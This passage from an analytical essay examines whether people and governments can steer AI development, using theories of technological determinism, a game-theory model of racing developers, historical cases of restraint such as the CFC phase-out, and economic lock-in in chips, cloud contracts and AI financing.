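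Jedlička is right that they say much more about how resistance fails than about how it succeeds. His own account has a similar gap, since he lists many possible social reactions without saying when each would prevail. The historical cases are also inconclusive, since he admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that suppressed revolts can leave the existing order stronger. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before any upheaval interrupted it.

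Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts, and a strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers. Jedlička's objection is strong if people organise while companies and states still depend on them, but Kulveit and colleagues are more likely to be right if people wait until AI does most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A union that saw this share rise every year would know that its threat to strike was weakening.

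## Whether groups can control what individuals cannot

Haff's rules of inaccessibility and impotence describe one person facing a very large system. Donges and colleagues object that he then treats humanity as equally weak and overlooks the states, movements and institutions through which people usually act on large technologies.

Donges and colleagues call the missing element macro-agency, the capacity of large social structures to "govern, influence, direct and transform" large technological ones. Voters or members must first influence an institution, such as a government, which must then change a technology, such as the electricity grid. The government may ignore its voters, or obey them and fail to change the grid. But people who can't change the grid directly may still have some hope of doing so through a government.

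They think a group's capacity to act, or macro-agency, comes from individuals linked in networks rather than from a will of its own. The group's rules and earlier choices heavily constrain that capacity. A parliament that wants to close coal plants still has to follow its procedures and honour the contracts that earlier governments signed.

Haff's rules leave open the possibility that a large enough alliance could influence the technosphere, provided its members can hold together. His rule of impotence applies only to parts much smaller than the whole, such as one driver in the world's road system, and he accepts that systems of similar size can affect each other directly. The United States, China and the European Union acting together would not be tiny compared with the technosphere. Haff could answer that governments and campaign groups are parts of the technosphere too, and he does list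 them among its contents, but his rule would still not cover an alliance of that size.

An alliance is also better able than a single minister to satisfy Ashby's law, because it can assign thousands of specialists to different parts of a problem and so respond to many more kinds of disturbance. But the specialists have to share what they know and act consistently, which gets harder as the alliance grows.

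### Society and technology changing each other

Unlike Haff, Donges and colleagues propose that society and technology coevolve, each continually changing the conditions under which the other develops. They want to model this as an adaptive network whose nodes are people, firms, states, machines and ecosystems, and whose links are the ways these depend on and influence one another. The nodes change in response to their links, and the links change too.

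Solar power shows how such a model might work. A household copies its neighbours and puts panels on the roof. The panels alter the flow of power through the local grid and give the household a reason to care about electricity law. Several such households form an association, which creates a new link to parliament, and the laws passed there affect what the next household does. Influence runs in both directions at every stage. The modeller would give each node rules for making decisions and measure how much those decisions changed the large-scale result, so the amount of human agency would be an output of the model instead of an assumption.

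Donges and colleagues had not built this model when they wrote. They said it would need an enormous amount of data and better theories of how governments, firms and consumers make decisions. They also said it should help people understand the system rather than predict a single future.

Donges and colleagues say that World3, the model that produced the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), has simulated the period since the early 1970s remarkably well, which is rather awkward for their argument. World3 calculates population, capital, farming, resources and pollution from fixed equations, with no planner choosing the best path. If a model without deliberate steering gets the world totals about right, such steering has probably not changed them much. That gives Haff some support at the largest scale, but it is weak evidence about particular technologies, because total resource use can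 stay on trend while governments remove one chemical or one kind of power station.

Their evidence for macro-agency is uneven. They cite two real changes, the worldwide ban on chlorofluorocarbons and Germany's nuclear phase-out. They also cite the plans to cut carbon emissions that followed the 2015 Paris agreement, but these were still only plans when they wrote.

Haff replied to these critics by name in 2023. They had called his theory incompatible with a view of sustainable development based on humanitarian principles. He answered that we need a detached look at physical necessity to see how far such principles can reach and which goals people cannot achieve. This is correct as a general point, since no treaty can make an engine produce more energy than it takes in. But the main limit he names, that energy use cannot keep accelerating forever, does not determine whether a government could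 restrict the training of AI models, and no law of physics forbids such a restriction. Haff's reply also does not answer the argument about groups.

### Competition between groups

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, took a position between these two in his article *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that people's choices are easiest to see at small scales, while at large scales competition limits which choices can last. He explained the idea again in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

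Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on how closely they look. Those who study the meetings where engineers settled on a design find people with ideas and interests making decisions, while those who study centuries find steady trends, such as growth in the energy that the most advanced societies can use. He compares them to scientists studying water. Those who see that wind makes ripples and thrown rocks make waves could easily dismiss a colleague who says that the Moon raises the whole sea, especially if she can't yet explain how.

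Dafoe explains the large-scale trends through military-economic adaptationism, which extends the competitive pressure behind weak determinism from single firms and armies to whole societies. A society can ignore a useful technology only until it runs short of resources or meets a stronger neighbour. An earlier historian had written that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

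Competition often works through anticipation. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels to find flaws without crashing a plane, and a minister may buy a weapon because she thinks her country would lose a war without it. Adding anticipation makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, since its supporters can attribute almost any peacetime decision to fear of a rival.

One of Dafoe's examples has this problem. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its tradition of local democracy. According to Dafoe, they lasted until the Second World War, when they had become too expensive. But Parliament created a body in 1926 to build a national grid. The episode shows costs overriding a political preference, but it is poor evidence for the effect of the war.

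In the newsletter essay *No True Scotland*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas accepts that competition matters in the history of technology but thinks it is hard to use as an explanation without survivorship bias. Historians know most about the winners, so whatever the winners used tends to look like what competition required. He also points out that well-equipped states have sometimes fallen to rivals who lacked their technology, as in the collapse of the Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean.

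Even so, Dafoe's theory helps identify which group needs to act. A state can usually overrule its own companies. But if those companies are racing against rivals abroad, a rule in one state may only put its own companies behind. The group that acts then needs to include the rivals.

### Two developers

An example from game theory shows why rivals may fail to act together even if they all want to. Two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or to restrain themselves by training their next model slowly and testing it fully. The invented numbers in the table show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

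| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 3 by also holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen without either developer being reckless or mistaken.

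Suppose a regulator catches a racing developer with probability q and imposes a penalty F, so the expected penalty is qF. Against a restrained rival, racing pays 5 − qF, which is less than the 3 from holding back once qF is above 2. Against a racing rival, it pays 1 − qF, which is less than the 0 from holding back once qF is above 1. With a penalty of 5 and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2.5, and both developers hold back. With a 30% chance, it is only 1.5, so each developer wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. The likely result is that only one races. Weak inspections could therefore reward whichever company cared least about the rules.

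Inspections without penalties would change nothing here, because A would race even if it were certain that B was holding back. They can be enough if racing is dangerous to the racer. Suppose a rushed model is likely to cause an accident that ruins its maker, so racing against a restrained rival is worth 2 to A instead of 5. A now prefers to hold back if B does, and races only if it expects B to race, so inspections that prove B is complying would remove A's reason to race.

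Repeated dealings can also sustain restraint. Imagine that the developers face the same choice again and again, that another round follows each one with probability d, and that each holds back until it catches the other racing and then races for good. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − d) to A. Racing at once gives 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, worth 5 + d/(1 − d) in all. Restraint is at least as good if

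3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. The agreement can hold if there is at least an even chance of another round.

Restraint is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to notice. If B needs k rounds to notice that A is racing, A collects 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/2. The required chance of another round rises from 50% to about 71% if detection takes two rounds, and to about 79% if it takes three.

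All this assumes that B can still hurt A after B finds out. A developer that expected one round of racing to give it a permanent lead would have nothing to fear from later rounds. Developers' belief in rapid recursive self-improvement is therefore bad for cooperation even if it is wrong. To cooperate, developers who held that belief would need an outside authority with large penalties, or a shared fear of accidents.

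### The phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy some of the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most of them. Spray makers had other propellants and switched quickly. Other uses kept growing, though, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

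In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont, the largest producer, had long argued against regulation, but in 1986 it supported international limits. In 1988 the company, which was in a good position to sell the replacements, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

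Governments then tightened the treaty. In 1990 they replaced the planned 50% cut with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and got help with their extra costs from a fund that richer countries paid into. Members could speed up cuts in chemicals already listed without ratifying a new treaty, which made it easier to adjust the cuts as the science improved.

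The Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs much as the two-developer example suggests. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. This penalty grew as more countries joined, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

Compliance was unusually easy to check because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main types, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The agreement survived even though the cheating had gone undetected for years.

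The case is a clear success for collective agency, and it passes the tests of duration and direction. It is a much weaker guide to what happens when competition is intense, because the United States, one of the largest users of CFCs, was never in a prisoner's dilemma. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the country would gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, since preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the replacements would cost.

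Haff can also accommodate the ban. People kept their refrigerators, and the phase-out did not limit the technosphere's supply of energy, so his theory gives no strong reason to expect resistance. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, a kind of surprise Haff would recognise, and governments agreed to cut them in 2016. The ban does refute the view that large technologies develop independently of human intentions, but Haff does not claim this in his careful statements.

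### Restraint under stronger pressure

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas thinks people underestimate how common such restraint is, because they remember the weapons that states built and rarely hear about those they planned but never built. People may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

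It is just as easy to overestimate restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, so it is hard to say how much restraint contributed to the decision to abandon them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases in which people could expect substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

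Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that by the middle of this century, countries will be forgoing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by not using it. Opposition from scientists has held back research that might have made governments more interested. But competitive pressure is weak, because other countries would share the effects if one country cooled the planet, so a country that refrains does not obviously fall behind. A large programme would also be hard to hide. Any single government has probably felt less temptation than the estimate suggests.

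Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since few technologies offer a clearer military advantage. Maas counts between 31 and 38 states that undertook or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most of them ended up without a bomb. For some governments, a nuclear-armed ally was a partial substitute. International inspectors could monitor many of the rest, because making the material for a bomb takes large and distinctive plants. Still, nine states have nuclear weapons, including India and Pakistan, each of which had a hostile neighbour. Competition clearly limited restraint, but it produced far fewer than the 30 or more nuclear powers that one might expect from a simple version of Dafoe's theory.

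Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years from the early seventeenth century. They brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunsmiths not to produce. He says that Japan lost the technology, but this is an overstatement, because villagers kept many old-fashioned guns to protect their crops from animals. Still, Japan's weapons fell far behind those of Europe and America. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

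Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that scholars have no principled way to exclude societies without factories, which a determinist might call irrelevant to modern ones, and should weigh each case individually. Japan's restraint lasted about two centuries, which would be an extraordinary success for any AI policy. It lasted because the sea and internal peace kept rivals away, and no AI company has similar protection.

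| Case | Competition | Substitute | Could others check compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Moderate | Yes, for nearly all uses | Yes, from the air | Almost complete phase-out |
| Geoengineering | Weak | Partly, by cutting emissions | Yes, if on a large scale | No large-scale use |
| Nuclear weapons | Strong, especially between hostile neighbours | Sometimes, an ally's protection | Often, at large plants | Most programmes abandoned, nine armed states |
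| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Weak until 1853 | Older weapons | Within Japan only | Lasted about two centuries |
| Frontier AI | Strong between companies, disputed between armies | Partly, narrower AI models | Partly, at data centres | Open |

Competition between AI companies is intense, and a pause by one does not bind the rest. The military contest is harder to judge. Paul Scharre, who studies AI in warfare, told Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks armed forces are competing to adopt the technology well, and he doesn't think "arms race" is the right name for that. If he is right, an agreement limited to training the largest models might constrain armies less than their governments fear. But companies' spending could sustain a race without help from defence ministries.

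Frontier models have substitutes for some purposes. A hospital that wants help reading X-rays can use a model trained only on medical images, and it loses little if nobody trains a larger general-purpose one. But a company whose business is selling the most capable general model has no equivalent of DuPont's replacements for CFCs. It would probably support limits only if it expected to earn as much under them.

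Frontier AI is harder to check than a bomb factory but easier to check than an ordinary computer program. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could find the buildings. From outside, they could not easily tell whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Researchers can also find ways to get the same performance from fewer chips, which would make training harder to detect, whereas CFCs always left traces in the air.

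Maas is also cautious about AI because the conditions that made it easier for states to give up a technology unilaterally are missing or weaker. Those technologies needed long and uncertain development, earned nothing along the way, belonged to one institution and were unpopular. AI's revenue seems the biggest obstacle to restraint, since each new model brings in money that helps pay for its successor. Maas concludes only that governments should study restraint before they rule it out, not that it is necessarily wise.

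### Believing that AI is inevitable

Donges and colleagues argue that perhaps the most fundamental weakness of Haff's theory is that reflexivity, people's ability to think about their relationship with technology and change their behaviour accordingly, seems to have no effect on the technosphere. Because people are reflexive, a theory of society can change society. If enough officials believe that nobody can control AI, they may not try, and the theory will appear to be right. A frightening forecast can also have the opposite effect, as in Jedlička's social singularity.

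Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such beliefs in the US Senate. She studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Three themes stood out: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values.

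William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush. Two witnesses at the hearing where he said this, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. The senators had therefore heard of the option, and Leach concludes that Blumenthal dismissed it because he saw AI development as inevitable.

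This is plausible, but her evidence can't establish it. She gives representative examples and no counts, so a reader cannot tell how often senators expressed the belief or disputed it. She coded only the testimony and set aside lobbying, which might explain the same behaviour. She also suggests that senators took their ideas from industry witnesses, but Senator Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, before the industry witness Dally did at the third. The witnesses were also more varied than she implies. She describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but her list has 21 names, with eight listed simply as technology industry and five more having a partial or former connection with it.

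Blumenthal's remark may also have been a prediction of what Congress and the companies would do, rather than a claim that technology follows a fixed path. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body, though Congress did not pass the proposal. So he thought AI could be regulated, whatever he believed about a pause. The hearings give some evidence that talk of inevitability can remove one option from discussion, but less that it persuades legislators to give up on regulation.

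*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Despite this shared belief, the governments pursued different policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves argue that the main camps in the debate over AI risk each treat the future as predetermined and so narrow the choice of policies. This argument poorly fits one of their three texts, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expects disaster from superhuman AI but wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate it, so it presumably believes a halt is possible.

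Dafoe is aware of the complaint that talk of inevitability deprives citizens of agency. He replies that a naive picture of what they can change does not help people, because they will waste effort where competitors or institutions resist just as strongly. They would do better to find places where effort has a lasting effect. This advice is sensible if the pessimistic picture is accurate, but repeating that picture does harm if it is accurate only because people believe it.

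The two-developer example can separate these possibilities. In the original version, beliefs make no difference because each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. A senator who calls that race inevitable is describing the incentives correctly, and inspections and penalties could do more to change them than optimistic speeches. In the version with accidents, A's choice depends on the probability p that B will hold back. Restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above one half. In this version, a confident public claim that everybody will race could be enough to start the race, by pushing p below one half.

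## Whether lock-in in AI amounts to loss of control

Even if AI developers trusted one another enough to slow down, they would still have to repay bonds, keep their chips in use and fulfil customer contracts. Geels and Haff both expect large technologies to be hard to change, but for different reasons. Geels treats the difficulty mainly as a cost that supporters of a new technology may be able to bear, while Haff treats it as the normal behaviour of a system that nobody controls. A government can find out how large a cost is and decide whether to pay it, but paying may have no effect if nobody controls the system.

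### How a lead turns into lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the standard theory of how such costs build up. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people adopt them. This can happen because makers learn from experience or because users gain from being compatible with one another. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of track gauge, which is worth more to a railway if connecting lines use it too.

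*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the theory, starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to keep left, everybody does, and no sensible driver would switch to the right for a small payment. The left may not be the better side, and nobody could have predicted the result from drivers' preferences.

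The same thing can happen when people do have preferences. Suppose users choose between technologies A and B one after another and keep what they choose. Half of them get 10 from A and 6 from B, and the other half get 6 from A and 10 from B. Everyone also gets 1 for each earlier adopter of the option they choose. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is Arthur's.)

At first each user picks her favourite, so the lead depends on who arrives. A user who prefers B switches to A once A leads by more than 4, because the extra adopters then outweigh her preference. Everybody then chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. If both kinds of user are equally likely to arrive next, one technology locks in after 25 users on average, and either technology is equally likely to win. A lead of three users raises A's chance to 80%.

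When A leads by 10, it is worth 6 more than B even to a user who would otherwise prefer B, so only a subsidy above 6 would lead her to choose B. Users who prefer A need a larger subsidy, and a government that can't tell the two groups apart has to offer everyone the larger amount. Each subsidised sale then cuts A's lead by one, so the next subsidy can be slightly smaller.

| A's lead | Subsidy that wins a user who prefers B | Subsidy that wins any user | Total cost of locking in B instead |
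|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 45 |
| 10 | 6 | 14 | 105 |
| 20 | 16 | 24 | 300 |

Each subsidy has to be slightly above the figure shown. For a lead of L, the total is (L + 4)(L + 5)/2, which grows roughly with the square of L when the lead is long. The total is always finite, and the government can stop paying once B has locked in. Arthur concludes that lock-in is "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies", which is true of small subsidies but does not mean change is impossible.

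Arthur warns that when governments want to keep both technologies in use, small subsidies to the loser fail, while large ones swing the whole market and drive out the winner. Physicists would call this pattern hysteresis, in which the point where a system changes depends on the direction of the push. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* gives the example of a magnet, which resists flipping until the field is strong enough, and flips at one field strength when the field is rising and at another when it is falling.

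Three of Arthur's assumptions matter for AI: users never switch after choosing, nobody owns the technologies, and the benefit of extra adopters never levels off. Arthur notes that if it does level off, both technologies can survive.

### The keyboard and its critics

The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to the 1860s and 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon had designs that did not jam, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

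David attributes this to touch typing, which instructors had developed on QWERTY machines. A typewriter was worth more to an office if trained typists could use it, and the whole system got cheaper as more people learned the same layout. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists. David writes that the larger system "was nobody's design", which sounds similar to Haff, but every step in David's account is a decision by a typist, an employer or a manufacturer.

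David also claims that the market chose the wrong keyboard. He cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout recovered the cost within ten days of full-time work. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis dispute this in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* and argue that harmful lock-in is much rarer than the theory suggests. A boy may part his hair on the left all his life because he once happened to, and lose nothing by it. A firm may buy the best machine it knows of and regret it when a better one appears. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only when people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not, which excludes both cases.

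Liebowitz and Margolis think such failures are unusual because somebody can normally profit by preventing them. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B becomes better once enough people use it. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine A and B as two towns competing for firms, each with a single landowner. If 100 firms will eventually come, the owner of A can profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, but the owner of B can spend up to 2,090. B's owner can therefore outbid A's and recover the money later in rents.

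The history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Sony introduced its Betamax format in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling four-hour recorders in the rival VHS format, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still lists VHS as an inferior winner, but Liebowitz and Margolis found little technical difference apart from VHS's bigger cassette, which allowed longer recordings. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a historian's account of the keyboard, reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets and found none. The laboratory result is weaker evidence, because an experiment can't easily reproduce decades of training or a half-built power station.

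The objection is a good answer to the claim that markets usually get stuck with bad products, but it is less useful for deciding whether a government can steer AI. First, a technology's owner can outbid a rival only with money she expects to collect from customers, and many of the harms people fear from AI would fall on people who are not customers. A company with a safer but less capable model cannot charge everyone whose risk it reduces. Second, Liebowitz and Margolis do not count a choice as a failure if nobody could have known better at the time. A government that discovers the harm ten years later may find that the choice was reasonable when people made it but is still very expensive to undo.

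### Chips, contracts and debt

Herrera considers an AI system infrastructure when other people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and would face serious disruption if it were replaced. By this standard, the layers of frontier AI differ a great deal.

Nvidia's chips are the closest parallel to the typewriter story. Since 2007 the company has offered CUDA, software for programming its chips, and engineers have written a lot of code for it. A rival chip may be just as fast and still be a poor purchase if the buyer has to rewrite and retest all its code. The largest developers can afford to do this. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips while continuing to use Amazon's and Nvidia's. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's chips already handle substantial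 live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek had an unusually strong reason to move, since American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. In the example's terms, the controls made A worse instead of making B better, and either change can bring a user back to B. But the case concerns answering customers' questions, which is easier to move to new chips than training a frontier model. It also shows only that DeepSeek could manage the switch, not that a hospital with three programmers could. Switching may become easier as AI gets better at rewriting code, whereas nineteenth-century typists had no similar help in changing keyboards.

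Cloud contracts lock customers in differently. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which finished an investigation of the cloud market in 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Some of those who stayed may have been satisfied, but the authority also found technical and commercial barriers, including fees for moving data out. Governments can lower such barriers directly, as the European Union's Data Act is due to do by banning most switching charges from January 2027. Such rules are often cheaper than subsidising a rival, because the government doesn't have to pay every customer who moves.

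The biggest buyers can add suppliers without dropping existing ones. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. A few days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. These deals made OpenAI less dependent on a single supplier but also committed it to spending far more on computing.

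The AI industry's debt increases the risk to people outside it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and makes stress in one market more likely to spread to others. According to the Bank's figures, reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

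EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that an even larger figure, slightly more than $4 trillion, combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. This figure needs some care because the companies will pay part of it only if something goes wrong. The purchase commitments are most relevant to lock-in, since they oblige companies to keep buying even if they change their minds.

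Money already spent has a more limited effect than people often assume. It can keep an existing data centre running, but it isn't a reason to build another. Imagine a data centre that cost $10 billion, earns $1 billion a year and costs $600 million a year to run. It would need 25 years to recover its cost, much longer than its chips will last, so building it was a mistake. The owner will still keep it running, because closing it would mean losing $400 million a year. If the owner goes bankrupt, whoever buys the building will probably run it too.

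Debt therefore protects existing data centres more than future ones. It could still discourage a government from limiting future ones, because a limit that lowered the companies' expected profits would also hurt their bondholders. The Bank of England does not discuss attempts to steer AI, but its warning implies that a sudden restriction could have costs well beyond the industry. The Bank also says that the British financial system has been resilient and that recent shocks have had only limited effects on other markets.

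The same dependence on investors also weakens the industry's position. Morningstar reports that companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week in November, though prices partly recovered. According to the Bank of England, uncertainty about how much AI investment will earn has already contributed to such swings. If investors lost confidence, the expansion could slow sharply without any government decision. Nobody would have controlled that slowdown either, but it would show that the growth can stop.

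### Scaling, habits and falling costs

AI developers also rely on scaling up training runs. They expect larger runs to produce better models, so they build data centres for them and hire people who know how to manage them. No leading developer appears to have abandoned this approach, so nobody has observed how difficult or expensive it would be to leave. David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote about the control of technology in the 1980s, described how competition can narrow the range of approaches that firms pursue. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that firms may compete entirely on improving one approach and stop exploring alternatives.

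Collingridge's "hedging circle" explains how such a path can seem to confirm itself. He noticed that energy planners who feared shortages more than waste assumed that demand would grow quickly and built plenty of power stations. Consumers responded to the ample supply by using more electricity, and the forecast came true. An AI company with spare computing power has a similar reason to put an assistant into every product and offer it cheaply, and the resulting use will seem to justify the next data centre. A regulator or investor could interrupt this circle by asking how much of the demand would remain at full price, even though from outside it looks like a system growing by itself.

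Falling costs are the best evidence against lock-in. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A firm content with last year's capability can soon get it from many suppliers, which makes it hard for any of them to lock in customers. But the estimate covers only the cost of using a given level of capability. It does not show that developers are less committed to training larger models, and they may well spend the savings on more computing.

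Users are not very tied to particular chatbots. Typists had to retrain to use a new keyboard layout, but someone who asks a chatbot questions in plain English can ask a rival the same questions without retraining. Switching is harder for companies because they connect models to their records, test them on their own work and train staff to check the results. It will probably get harder as they reorganise more of their work around AI. AI agents with access to a person's email, calendar and bank account could make switching harder for individuals too.

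### Changing supplier is not leaving AI

Most of the movement described so far is between suppliers. DeepSeek changed chips to keep serving its model, and OpenAI added cloud providers to train and run more AI. A customer who moves to a cheaper chatbot still uses AI. Lock-in to one company or design can therefore weaken while society's commitment to AI itself grows stronger.

The transition model explains the competition between suppliers well, including why Nvidia has kept its position and why a rival might gain ground after an outside shock such as export controls. Arthur's theory adds an estimate of how large a push the rival would need. Haff's account explains little about which company wins, but it fits the fact that the service continues while its parts change, just as the power grid in his example kept running when engineers rerouted the current.

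People could still end the service. Most organisations could do without frontier AI in 2026, though they would lose some convenience and output, and investors would take large losses.

Reversing lock-in may be harder with AI than in Arthur's example, because the alternative to AI is often just to do the work without it. In Arthur's example, the government can stop the subsidy once B has locked in. But a translation agency that gives up AI gains little when another agency does the same, and may lose customers to those that don't, so the government might have to keep paying agencies or enforcing a rule indefinitely. Human work does have some increasing returns. While enough agencies employ translators, universities keep teaching translation and new translators can learn from experienced ones. If most translators left the profession, a later government would have to rebuild the courses as well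 as persuade the agencies.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, show that reducing one kind of lock-in can increase the other. They help customers leave an expensive supplier. But Morningstar reports the Bank of England's warning that users can more easily disable the safeguards on these models. A company also can't recall copies of a model it has published. A government that wants to restrict a particular use may find it easier to deal with one dominant company than with thousands of people running their own copies. More competition between suppliers can therefore increase customers' control while reducing the government's.

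Lock-in in AI therefore mostly makes change expensive, as the transition model implies. It would become a loss of control if the only people able to pay for change had no reason to, or if the price rose beyond what any government could afford before anyone knew the change was worthwhile. A laboratory can afford to switch chips and does so when it benefits. Nobody benefits as directly from reducing the world's overall dependence on AI, so governments would have to pay most of the price. Haff's pessimism is more convincing here, but it describes a problem of who pays, and governments have solved such problems before.

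### When intervention is cheapest

Collingridge is best known for a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). This claim is weaker than Haff's, since costly and slow control is still possible.

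In the earlier example, the cost of making B dominant rises from 10 at the start to 105 once A leads by 10. If officials will learn whether A is harmful only at that point, acting at once is cheaper on average when the chance that A is harmful is more than about one in ten. However, this leaves out what users lose if officials suppress A and it was harmless, which could easily be the larger sum.

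Collingridge advised making mistakes easy to correct, so that less depends on guessing right. He favoured keeping several options open, choosing technologies with low fixed costs and taking decisions in small steps. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. A giant AI data centre has most of these features. Ten smaller sites built in stages would cost more for the same computing power, but the owner or a regulator could stop building after the third.

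Genus and Stirling point out that he does not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests. Taking small steps is also a disadvantage when rivals take large ones. But his approach requires less foresight from officials than picking the right technology does, and it suggests that the right time to act differs for each layer of AI.

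| Layer | Cheapest moment to intervene | What makes it dearer later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and software | When buyers replace old chips | More code written for one maker's chips |
| Cloud contracts | Before signing or renewal | Minimum purchases, and records held by one provider |
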